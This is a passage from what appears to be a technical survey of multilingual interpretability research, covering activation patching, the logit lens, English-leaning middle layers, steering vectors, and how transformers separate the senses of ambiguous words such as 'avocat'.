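Dumas and colleagues took their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, such as *book* and *lemon*. These words have clear translations in many languages, so they are good for testing the method, but we can learn little from them about the words needed for an experiment on word senses.

French *avocat* can mean lawyer or avocado. The average for LAWYER could include German *Anwalt* and Spanish *abogado*, neither of which means avocado. A successful patch would show that the model can use a shared LAWYER, but not how it represents *avocat* before the context settles the sense, or whether the French state for the lawyer sense matches the shared one. A translation prompt is particularly unhelpful because it presents the word without a sentence around it. Mathewson found that some words with two senses agree poorly across languages,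 which is another reason not to assume that the results for *book* apply to *avocat*.

This experiment can't test words that have no equivalent in the other languages, such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, because averaging needs a word for the concept in each source language and scoring needs one in the target language. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues had the model write a definition of the patched concept, which would suit such words better, but they used picturable words there too.

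Körner and colleagues included abstract and uncommon nouns in their tests, and their results suggest that languages share some concepts more fully than others. With English as the output language, patching failed more often for less frequent words, and for some words it almost never worked. With French and Spanish inputs, patching did worse than ordinary translation on the rarest concepts. A researcher therefore needs to check each concept in the experiment, since a good average over common nouns can hide failures on rare ones.

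### Whether language or content comes first

In the translation experiments, the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) report what seems to be the opposite order when models recall facts, in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They tested two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM 9B, which process the prompt and the answer in one stack of layers, and mT5, which reads the input with a separate encoder. They used only facts the model got right, and patched the last token's state from an English prompt into prompts in other languages.

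In one experiment, the two prompts ask for the same relation but about different subjects. For example, the English prompt is "France's capital is" and the Spanish prompt asks for the capital of Germany. In EuroLLM, the patch produced the English name of the German capital in 34.2% of the Spanish cases, and the equivalent result in 65.7% of the Arabic cases. It produced the source prompt's answer in the other language in only 5.0% of the Spanish cases and 4.5% of the Arabic cases. As in the translation experiments, the output language can therefore change before the last token contains the answer.

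In the other experiment, the subject stays the same and the relation changes. The Spanish prompt now asks for the official language of France. If the patch makes the model answer *París*, it has changed the relation to "capital of" but not the output language. This happened in 41.7% of the Spanish cases and 61.7% of the Russian ones. The patch changed the language but not the relation in 2.8% and 9.3% of cases, respectively.

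The full order is relation, then language, then answer. The two groups of researchers compare different kinds of content, although both describe their findings as opposite. The relation specifies what to look up, and its counterpart in a translation prompt is the instruction to translate. Dumas and colleagues' source and target prompts share that instruction, so swapping states between them can't show when the instruction appears in those states. Their concept corresponds to the answer in factual recall, and both come after the language. The difference between the tasks therefore explains most of the disagreement.

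The result also depends on the type of model. In mT5, the relation and the language reach the last token at about the same layers, and patches rarely changed the relation alone. Relation-first answers were also rare (4 of 102 cases) in EuroLLM for Vietnamese, which was not among its training languages.

### A finer map of the layers

A patch that improves an answer may have supplied its content, or only a general signal such as the output language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separate the two by changing where the patched state comes from. They choose sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English and badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then change the last token's state in the bad run, one layer at a time, using one of four sources:

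- the good run on the same sentence (*matched*)
- a good run on a different sentence (*shuffled*)
- the average of all the good runs (*mean*)
- the average of the good runs minus the average of the bad ones, which they add as a steering vector (*mean difference*)

Only the matched state contains information about the particular sentence. If the other three work equally well, the effect doesn't depend on the sentence's content. The researchers used 22 pairs of translation directions, and nine language pairs for Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test.

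In Gemma 3 4B, the first change comes between layers 15 and 16. For six pairs in which the good run translates into English, the researchers compared the patched output with an English reference translation using chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared characters and words. The matched state raised the score over that of the unpatched output by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16, while the shuffled state raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points. The mean and the steering vector did about as well. At this point, the state supplies a switch to English that is the same for every sentence.

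Content begins to transfer at layer 17. When both directions have the same target language, the matched state improves the translation by 1.79 points, while the shuffled state makes it 2.35 points worse. The change is clearer in the reading test, where accuracy with the matched state rises from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled state stays near 0.25, which is chance for four answers.

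The choice of a specific non-English language mostly comes later, around layers 22 to 24. The same order appears in two other models.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy, matched | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
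| Reading accuracy, shuffled | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The evidence for these stages varies in strength. In Llama, the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, so it is harder to separate from the arrival of content. The late stage is weakest for closely related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. At layer 24 in Gemma, patching in the matched state changed the output language in only 6–7% of those cases, compared with 0–3% without a patch. The peak was much higher for languages with different scripts, at 44% for Khmer and Chinese.

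The late stage seems to contradict Dumas and colleagues, whose patches changed the output to Italian before they changed the concept, but the choice of source language may explain this second disagreement. Qian and Scherrer find that other widely used languages in Latin script can switch early, as English does, and Italian is probably one of them. If so, a source prompt that translates into Russian or Chinese could show the opposite order, with the concept changing before the language. Confirming this would require repeating the experiment with other languages.

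Qian and Scherrer also tested whether sparse autoencoder features could cause the switch to English. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active parts, called features. In Gemma, adding or removing features for particular languages left the share of English output at its usual 0–5%, while the matched state, the mean and the steering vector raised it to 76–97%. For closely related languages, the result was reversed. Fifty features captured 91–95% of the difference between the averages, but changing the selected features did not switch the language. Likewise, finding a clear direction for a sense would not prove that adding it changes the output.

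These layer numbers describe one position in the prompt. Qian and Scherrer point out that a patch can fail because other tokens still carry the original information. The maps therefore suggest where to start looking for the best layer for a sense vector, but they don't identify it.

### Running the check on a new word

None of these studies ran the averaging test for both senses of an ambiguous word, but a researcher could adapt it for *avocat* as follows.

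1. Choose source languages that have separate words for LAWYER and AVOCADO, and leave out French and English. Spanish *abogado* and *aguacate* are suitable.
2. Average the states for each concept at the last token of its word. Patch the average into a prompt that translates an unrelated French word, such as *jupe* ("skirt"), into English.
3. Start at a fairly early layer and patch all later ones too. In Llama 2 7B, this worked from any starting layer up to 15, and in EuroLLM 1.7B up to about 14.
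4. Score whole words against the list of acceptable answers for each sense. Compare the results with ordinary translation and with an average taken within one pair of languages.
5. Repeat the patch with each source language alone. If only the average works, the concept may vary too much between languages for a French vector to transfer.
6. Take French states for *avocat* from sentences that make the sense clear before the word appears, and patch these in as well.
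7. Compute the difference between LAWYER and AVOCADO separately in each language, including French and English, and compare the directions by cosine similarity.

Step 7 comes closest to the question a steering experiment depends on. For *Waldeinsamkeit*, the researcher must patch from German and ask for an English definition. A patch from *Einsamkeit*, the German word for ordinary solitude, would be a useful comparison, because a definition that fits both words would show that the forest part of the meaning had been lost.

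## Checking whether the shared representation leans on English

The patching experiments suggest that languages share much of the representation of a concept like BOOK, but they do not show which language's distinctions between meanings that representation follows. Many large models were trained on far more English than any other language, so their intermediate layers may divide up meanings roughly as English words do.

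If the middle layers lean on English, Mandarin 哥哥 ("older brother") and 弟弟 ("younger brother") may have nearly the same state there, because English uses *brother* for both. That would leave little difference for a sense vector to capture. English ambiguities could also spread to other languages. For example, the states for French *droit* (the tax) and *devoir* (the obligation) could be closer together than their meanings justify, since both can translate as *duty*. For *avocat*, a lean towards English would help, because English has a separate word for each sense.

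Whether either problem occurs is an open question. The available experiments mostly test ordinary words, facts and grammar, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

The calculation after a transformer's last layer uses an *unembedding matrix* U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to a state from an earlier layer:

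z = U h_n(j)

P(t) = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z_s) over all tokens s)

Here h_n(j) is the state of the last token after layer j, rescaled as the model would rescale it before its final step. The score z_t measures how well that state lines up with the row for token t. These scores show which word the model would produce if it stopped at layer j.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?* to look for a language that the model works in internally. In one example, when Llama 2 7B translates French *fleur* into Chinese, the last layer correctly gives 花, but the most likely word in several middle layers is *flower*, although the prompt contains no English.

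### The detour through English in Llama 2

Llama 2's training text is 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both the Chinese word and its translation directly from the lens. The model had to translate into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

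In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the last layer. The researchers examined translation in the 80-layer, 70B model in more detail.

| Layers | Language that dominates | Entropy | Token energy |
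|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None | About 14 bits | About 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low | Rises to 30% |

*Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, so the early layers are close to a uniform guess. *Token energy* measures how closely a state lines up with the rows of U, compared with how closely the rows line up with each other. It stays low while English dominates, so most of the state lies in directions that have little effect on the lens.

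Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages. They reject the simpler explanation that the model translates everything into English and back.

### Why an English word does not prove an English concept

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the lens can produce an English word from a state that encodes no language. It follows a three-dimensional sketch by Wendler and colleagues. The state's first component is language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second is the concept FLOWER, and the third is everything else.

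| | Language | FLOWER | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Row of U for *flower* | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Row of U for 花 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Multiplying the matching components and adding the products gives *flower* a score of 4 and 花 a score of 3. *Flower* is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely, only because its row has a larger FLOWER component. If a later layer adds 1 to the state's language component, *flower*'s score falls to 3 and 花's rises to 4, so the Chinese word becomes more likely. The third component doesn't affect the lens's scores, though later layers can use it.

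The vocabulary can also favour English. In the study, only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German words and 13% of the Russian words were single tokens. A word that the tokenizer splits has no row of its own, so the lens can show only its first piece. In the repetition task, English appeared first for most languages, but Chinese, whose test words were all single tokens, appeared at least as early. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens.

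English has no single token for "older brother", so the lens could show *brother* for 哥哥 even if the state also represents the brother as older. If the lens shows *duty* for a French text, the state could represent a tax, an obligation or both. The lens can reveal a lean towards English words, but we need other evidence to learn whether the model loses distinctions between senses as a result.

### Content words and function words

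Wendler and colleagues tested single-word answers. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the lens to open-ended text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Each of their four models wrote 720 sentences. GPT-4o compared each word with the English words the lens had found and rated the closest match from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a word as routed through English if the match was rated 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation), and they checked 100 ratings by hand.

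The percentages of words routed through English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* are:

| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya 23 35B | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

The lean on English varies by type of word, which the averages don't show. In Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the middle layers, while prepositions and determiners rarely did. For example, when Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, English equivalents appeared for *eau* ("water"), *lac* ("lake") and *soleil* ("sun"), but not for *du* or *le*. A sense experiment on a noun such as *avocat* therefore uses one of the types of word that lean most on English.

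Shared spellings inflate some of these figures, because *water* is the same word in Dutch and English, but they can't explain the Mandarin figures. More seriously, there is no similar count for another language, such as Spanish, to compare with the count of English equivalents. The lens is also biased towards words with their own tokens, which affects the count.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the mix of training languages partly explains why some models use English more than others. Aya, with 23 main languages, used English least, and Gemma, which they list as trained only on English, used it most. The training mix does not explain why Mixtral used English more than Llama did for French and German, since both models were trained substantially on those languages. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models may rely more on English.

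### Vectors from English steer better

To test whether the English lean affects the output, Schut and colleagues tried to make models use particular words. Their dataset has 72 target words, each with 10 example sentences and 10 open-ended prompts in English and the four other languages. GPT-4o wrote them and native speakers corrected them. The researchers built a vector for each word by subtraction, as in

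v = h(love) − h(hate)

They added this topic vector with a strength of 5 and a language vector with a strength of 10. They chose both strengths using five held-out words. They counted a result as successful if the sentence contained the target word and was not repetitive or incoherent.

English vectors generally worked best, even against vectors from the language of the prompt and output. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. On average, steering worked at 20–40% of the layers tested. The paper plots the success rates as bars without printed values, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine. Schut and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which English vectors worked about as well as vectors from the target language, or slightly better.

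According to Schut and colleagues, vectors from every language should work equally well if the concepts are universal. But this assumes that researchers can estimate the vectors equally well in every language. Suppose all languages share a direction u, and the Dutch examples give

v_Dutch = u + e_Dutch

where e_Dutch is error. If the model represents Dutch words less reliably, this error is larger, and the Dutch vector will steer less well even in Dutch. Tokenization is one possible cause, because the target words average 1.39 tokens in English and 2.09 in Dutch under Llama's tokenizer. The averaging test also suggested that models represent some input words poorly. The steering result is therefore compatible with both an English-centred space and a neutral one that the model reaches more reliably from English.

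One way to separate these explanations is to use many more Dutch sentences. Random error shrinks as the number of examples grows, so if the Dutch vector then performs as well as the English one, that would suggest an estimation problem. If its performance levels off below that of the English vector, either the space leans towards English or the model makes systematic errors in Dutch.

The result is harder to explain if each language has completely separate concepts, because a Dutch vector should then work best in Dutch. Topic vectors from different languages also had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Under the simple interaction model from the previous section, the language-specific part of a concept would then be about 35% as long as the distance between the two shared concepts. Adding a language vector made the topic vectors more similar, so some of their difference is related to language.

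The same dataset could help answer the question about senses. It lists 哥哥, 弟弟 and 兄弟 (a general word for brothers) as Mandarin equivalents of *brother*, and both *Tor* (the goal in football) and *Ziel* (an aim) as German equivalents of *goal*. A success score that accepts either German word does not show which meaning the vector made more likely. If a researcher built a vector for *goal* from English sentences about football and counted *Tor* and *Ziel* separately, a rise in both would suggest that the English ambiguity carries over into German.

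### Facts in the same layers

Schut and colleagues also tested facts about capital cities, using *causal tracing*. The researcher adds random noise to the tokens for the country until the model loses the answer, then restores one clean hidden state at a time. For Canada, the effect of a state is

P(Ottawa | state restored) − P(Ottawa | noise only)

In all four models, the important states were in similar layers across languages. Some were in the middle layers at the country's name, and others were in later layers where the model seems to recall the city. However, a model can use the same layers for two languages without using the same vectors.

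To compare the vectors themselves, the researchers blended the states for one fact in two languages:

α h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α) h(English prompt)

As in the averaging test, if the languages share a representation of a fact, a model should still be able to recall the fact from the blended states. Accuracy with the blended states generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, which supports a shared representation. The models were most likely to answer in English, but that could come from a bias toward English output rather than an English representation of the fact.

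### Shared features for grammar

Sparse autoencoder features let researchers compare languages without decoding states into words. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained linear classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as number, gender and tense, in up to 23 languages. For each property and language, they selected the 32 features with the greatest effect on the classifier.

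These sets overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. At 50%, two sets of 32 features share about 21. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was about the same in the two models, even though English dominates Llama's training and Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages.

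Brinkmann and colleagues then removed from Llama's states every feature that mattered in at least two languages. This reduced the classifiers' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

They also changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, with 64 examples in each setting. Changing a single feature was often enough to turn a singular verb into a plural one, for example, usually without affecting the other grammatical properties they measured. For some properties, one feature was not enough. The interventions often needed values far above those that occur naturally, and some made the output nonsensical.

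This is good evidence that languages can share features, but *plural* is a very different kind of meaning from LAWYER. Schut and colleagues also found that function words are less likely than nouns to pass through English, so grammar may lean less on English than word meaning does. The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. Brinkmann and colleagues still expect the shared concepts to be biased towards English.

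*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, presented at a 2025 ICML workshop, compares early, middle and late layers of Gemma 2 2B in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. It found mostly shared features in the early layers, and both shared and language-specific features in the middle ones. Each of the five languages had its own features, which is evidence against a middle stage that uses only English. Steering in the early layers moved Arabic states towards the shared features, and the paper offers this as an explanation for better performance on a task where the model identifies the indirect object in a sentence.

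### Swapping parts of an antonym prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that approximates parts of the model with 30 million features, and used it to map how features influence one another and the answer. To test the map, they changed groups of features in the original model.

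| What they replaced | Where | Result in each language |
|---|---|---|
| "Antonym" with "synonym" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" |
| "Small" with "hot" | Early features at the word for "small" | An antonym of "hot" |
| Features for the prompt's language | First few layers, last token | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

For the first swap, the researchers had to set the synonym features to 6 times their normal activation. The answer changed at about 4 times normal activation in all three languages. This similarity suggests that these features play much the same role in each language, although the strength is well outside the normal range.

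Lindsey and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified map for every prompt. They conclude that the model uses multilingual features but has English as its default output. The features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words *large* and *big*, while other languages depend more on extra features that select a word in the right language.

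That explanation would also account for the English words in the logit lens. However, the replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" both came from English prompts. A fuller test would also take them from French and Chinese prompts and check whether they work equally well in English. Lindsey and colleagues also selected this example from their successes, and it involves a simple pair of words. They say their maps provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

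Later papers sometimes state these findings more strongly than the original researchers did. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites work by Wendler, Schut, Lindsey and their colleagues as evidence of "English-thinking", and attributes to Lindsey and colleagues the view that English is the default *internal* representation. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) instead presents the evidence for both an English intermediate stage and language-independent concepts.

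### Models trained with less English

If a shared middle stage depends on English, it should disappear in a model trained without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested this in the preprint *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025, revised February 2026). They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90% to 20%. They also trained a model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The tokenizers were trained on text balanced evenly across languages, so English had no advantage in tokenization.

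For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity is spread over the languages:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's activity in each language. A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all five languages, about 0.43 if it is equally active in only two, and 0 if it is active in only one. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the end. Every mixture showed this pattern, including the one without English, where the peak was at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B showed it too, but models with only four layers did not.

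English is therefore not necessary for a shared middle stage. We can't tell from the score whether that stage follows English distinctions when English dominates the training, because a feature that merges 哥哥 and 弟弟 could be active in all five languages and score 1. Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may still align more closely with it. The models they studied are also very small by current standards. Their early layers were mostly language-specific, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the Gemma study found mostly shared features in early layers. The location of the shared stage may therefore depend on the model or the method.

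In one example, from the model with 20% English, some features connected Arabic *qalb* ("heart") with its older sense of change or transformation. This is only one observation, but it suggests that a model can also learn links between meanings from languages other than English.

The words the lens finds can change with a model's main training language. Schut and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues on two models trained on a substantial amount of Japanese, whose middle layers favoured Japanese. This is consistent with a lean towards the main training language, though the finding depends on the same lens and vocabulary.

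### Checking a particular distinction

A researcher can test for blurring by measuring how far apart two meanings are in the middle layers. For 哥哥 (older brother) and 弟弟 (younger brother), the researcher would collect states from Mandarin sentences that differ only in which brother they mention. A small distance isn't enough to show blurring, because the two meanings are similar in any language. The distance should be compared with those for other pairs of Mandarin words that speakers rate as equally similar but that English has separate words for. The Multi-SimLex similarity ratings described earlier can help to find such pairs.

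If pairs that share an English word are consistently closer than the matched pairs, the model may be following English distinctions. Repeating the measurement in a model trained mainly on Chinese would show whether the difference shrinks. The same comparison works for *droit* and *devoir* in French. Patching can then show whether a smaller distance matters. If the state for 哥哥, patched into a new Mandarin sentence, still makes the model write about an older brother, the model has kept the distinction between older and younger brothers despite any lean towards English.

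## How a model picks among the senses of a word

The French word *avocat* ("lawyer" or "avocado") enters a transformer as the same vector in every text, so the model has to infer the sense from the surrounding words. To steer between the two senses, a researcher needs to know what that starting vector contains and at which layers the hidden states for the two senses separate.

### What the input vector contains

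Before transformers, language software commonly gave each word one fixed vector, called a *static embedding*, based on the words that appear near it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what this vector contains when a word has several senses. Suppose someone replaced every *tie* in the training text with *tie1* for the clothing and *tie2* for a drawn match, then trained a separate vector for each. For a word with two senses, the paper proves that the original vector is approximately

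v_word ≈ [f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for the senses, and f₁ and f₂ are the number of times each occurs. The proof uses a simplified model of text in which a word's vector depends linearly on the average of its contexts. The average weights each sense by how often it occurs. If 19 out of 20 uses of *avocat* meant a lawyer, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05.

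To test the formula, the researchers merged random pairs of words into invented words with two "senses" and trained new vectors. With the GloVe method, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity to the predicted sums of 0.91 for 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. For real ambiguous words, they checked only that the word's vector lies close to some combination of its sense vectors, which they estimated from WordNet definitions and examples. The cosine similarity was 0.72 to 0.76, which supports the idea of a sum but doesn't test the weights.

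Recovering the senses from a single vector is harder, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 directions that the whole vocabulary could share, and described each word with at most five of them. For *tie*, they found directions close to *trousers* and *blouse*, to *scoreline* and *goalless*, and to *wires* and *cables*. They also found one related to opera singers, which was a mistake. Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea to hidden states.

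A transformer's input table also has one vector per token, but the model learns it differently, so the frequency weights apply only roughly. Svozil adds that the states in later layers need not follow the weighted sum at all.

If the formula holds even roughly, the input vector for a false friend should favor the meaning that is more frequent in the training data, because every language that uses the token shares that vector. Suppose *coin* is a single token and equally common in English and French text, and the training data is 50% English and 6% French. The English meaning would then have a weight of 50/56, or about 0.89, and the French meaning, "corner", only 0.11. In a French sentence, the context would have to overcome this bias toward the English meaning.

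### How context separates the senses

An attention head brings context into each position by weighting every position it can attend to. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that connect an ambiguous noun to the word that determines its sense, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb".

One study used 504 pairs of English sentences, each pair sharing a noun, and human ratings of how related the noun's two meanings are. At each layer of the Pythia models, it measured the cosine distance between the noun's two hidden states and tested how well these distances explain the ratings. The best layer explained 15% of the variation in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, 52% in a model with 410 million, and 60% in one with 6.9 billion. Agreement between people was 64% on the same scale. Even fairly small models therefore separate senses well, and making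 them larger adds little.

In the smallest model, one head in layer 3 gave the cue word 76% of its attention on average. However, the cue always came directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would score just as high. Rivière and Trott therefore put "kind of" between the cue and the noun in one test, and used a verb as the cue in another ("polished the case", "filed the case"). With these changes, the smallest model's heads attended to the cue less reliably, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model continued to attend to it. Disabling the selected heads made both models worse at separating senses, but the effect was clearer in the smaller one. Larger models may use more heads for this task.

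The researchers left out the dataset's ambiguous verbs because the words that clarify their meaning come later, as in "broke the promise". Late cues are a particular problem in French, where most adjectives follow the noun, as in *un avocat mûr* ("a ripe avocado").

### The layers where senses separate

The shared spelling has a strong influence well into the model. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the neuron activations for 407 English nouns and verbs in nine models, using a corpus in which people had marked each word's sense. They calculated the ratio

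R = (A − B) / (C − D)

where each letter is an average similarity between two occurrences:

- A: the same word in different senses
- B: different words with the same sense
- C: the same word in the same sense
- D: different words with different senses

If R is above zero, sharing a spelling makes two occurrences more similar than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the 12 layers. It stayed above zero at every layer of every model the researchers measured layer by layer. In Llama 2 70B, it averaged 0.45.

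Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this overlap does not simply come from the input vectors, for which R is 0.71 to 0.88, but their own test would require R to be higher than that inside the model. GPT-2's figures fit a simpler explanation, in which the overlap starts with the shared input vector and context gradually reduces it. The overlap does little harm to a sense vector because both sets of examples contain the same word, so subtracting their averages removes much of what the word form contributes.

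In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features separate a word's senses. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different ones, and checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences. The top feature for *space* favoured words like *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity* when the word meant outer space, and *occupied* and *vacated* when it meant a gap between teeth.

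In GPT-2 small, different senses of a word had different top features more often from about layer 6 onwards. Within layer 4, this happened most often in the output of the attention heads, as we would expect if attention brings in the context. But an autoencoder that activates features at random gets the best possible score on this measure, because its top feature is almost never the same twice. The attention output also did worse on a score that rewards using the same feature for the same sense, so some of its advantage may come from inconsistent features. The comparison between layers has a similar weakness, because the autoencoders reconstructed the deeper layers less accurately.

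Other studies find the best layers elsewhere. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found word meaning in context was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers. In encoder models, which read text in both directions, later layers are usually more informative. *Lost in Context?* (2022) found that in models of this general type, the similarity between different words with the same sense rose from 0.3–0.7 in the bottom layers to 0.6–0.9 at the top.

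| Model | Where senses were clearest | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | From about layer 6 of 12 | Different top features |
| Llama 2 | Layers 6–8 of 32 | Word meaning in context |
| Pythia 14M | Layer 3 | Match with human ratings |
| Pythia 410M | Layer 24, the last | Match with human ratings |

These results don't give researchers one depth to use for every model. Models also don't move steadily from spelling to meaning. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier identified the input token most accurately from the earliest layers. Its accuracy fell in the middle layers, partly recovered in later ones, and fell again near the end. A layer where the senses are easy to tell apart may also come too late to affect the output much, so researchers have to test the effect of steering there too.

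### Features and neurons for one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa found that many features are less specific than they appear, which may make it harder to find a single feature for steering toward the lawyer sense. In published autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, 18–36% of the features active on ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses. One feature did this for 232 words, including *foot*, *church* and *dance*, although its automatic label described words that intensify sound or scale.

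A larger autoencoder doesn't necessarily solve this. Increasing the number of features for GPT-2 from 32,000 to 128,000 hardly changed the share of features that blend senses. Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy improved with size but levelled off at about 64 times the width of the hidden state, which is about 49,000 features for GPT-2 small, whose states have 768 numbers. Before steering with a feature for LAWYER, a researcher should therefore check that it stays inactive when *avocat* means the fruit.

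Individual neurons can also favour one sense, but fewer than 1% of the neurons in Ait Hou and Hwa's study responded very differently to a word's two senses. To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers replaced their activations with average values and measured the change in *perplexity*, which rises when a model predicts text less well. The table shows the results for 53 words in GPT-2.

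| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Respond equally to both | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is good evidence that a model can have parts that affect one sense and have little effect on the other. The result for sense A is weaker evidence, because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

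### When EuroLLM develops shared concepts

The experiments above tested how models separate senses within English. Körner and colleagues provide some evidence about senses in translation. They repeated the averaging test described earlier throughout the training of EuroLLM 1.7B, using 11 languages with very different shares of the training data.

| Languages | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| English | 50%, then 32.5% in the last phase |
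| Spanish, French | About 6% each |
| Mandarin | 3–4% |
| Russian, Polish | 2–3% each |
| Estonian, Finnish | About 1% each |
| Cantonese, Swahili, Welsh | Not included |

Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts develop early in training, without a long period in which each language has its own. Because English dominates the data, the model might instead have learned English concepts first and linked other languages to them later. To check this, they also patched in states from prompts that simply repeat an English word. When the answer was in English, early in training these states worked better than the averages over other languages, but the averages were not far behind. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, the averages did at least as well as the English states.

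How well a language connects to those concepts depends on the training data. Ordinary translation was more accurate for languages with a larger share of that data, and mostly failed for Welsh and Swahili. The model translated Cantonese fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin. Patching made the input language matter less, since it replaces the input word's state. The output language still mattered, and the gains were largest for English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian.

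Translation improved again in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The researchers suggest this came from new parallel texts, which linked many languages directly instead of mainly through English. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34.4% in the same phase, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

The averaging test also worked in Apertus 8B, whose training data includes 1,811 languages, and in OLMo-2 7B, trained on an English corpus that probably contains some other languages by accident. In OLMo-2, states from English prompts generally worked better than the averages, particularly early in training. A model can therefore develop some shared concepts from very little multilingual text, but more seems to help.

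### How native speakers labelled the errors

Because automatic scoring accepted only the expected word, Körner and colleagues also asked native speakers to label the patched answers.

| Label | Expected word → answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | *poverty* → *poverty* | Correct |
| Synonym | *outlander* → *foreigner* | Correct |
| Different grammatical form | *actor* → *actress* | Partly correct |
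| Broader term | *liquor* → *drink* | Partly correct |
| Narrower term | *insect* → *honeybee* | Partly correct |
| Another term of the same kind | *skirt* → *dress* | Partly correct |
| Untranslated | *culture* → *cultura* | Partly correct |
| Related concept | *archer* → *arrow* | Partly correct |
| Unrelated | *aunt* → *sheep* | Wrong |

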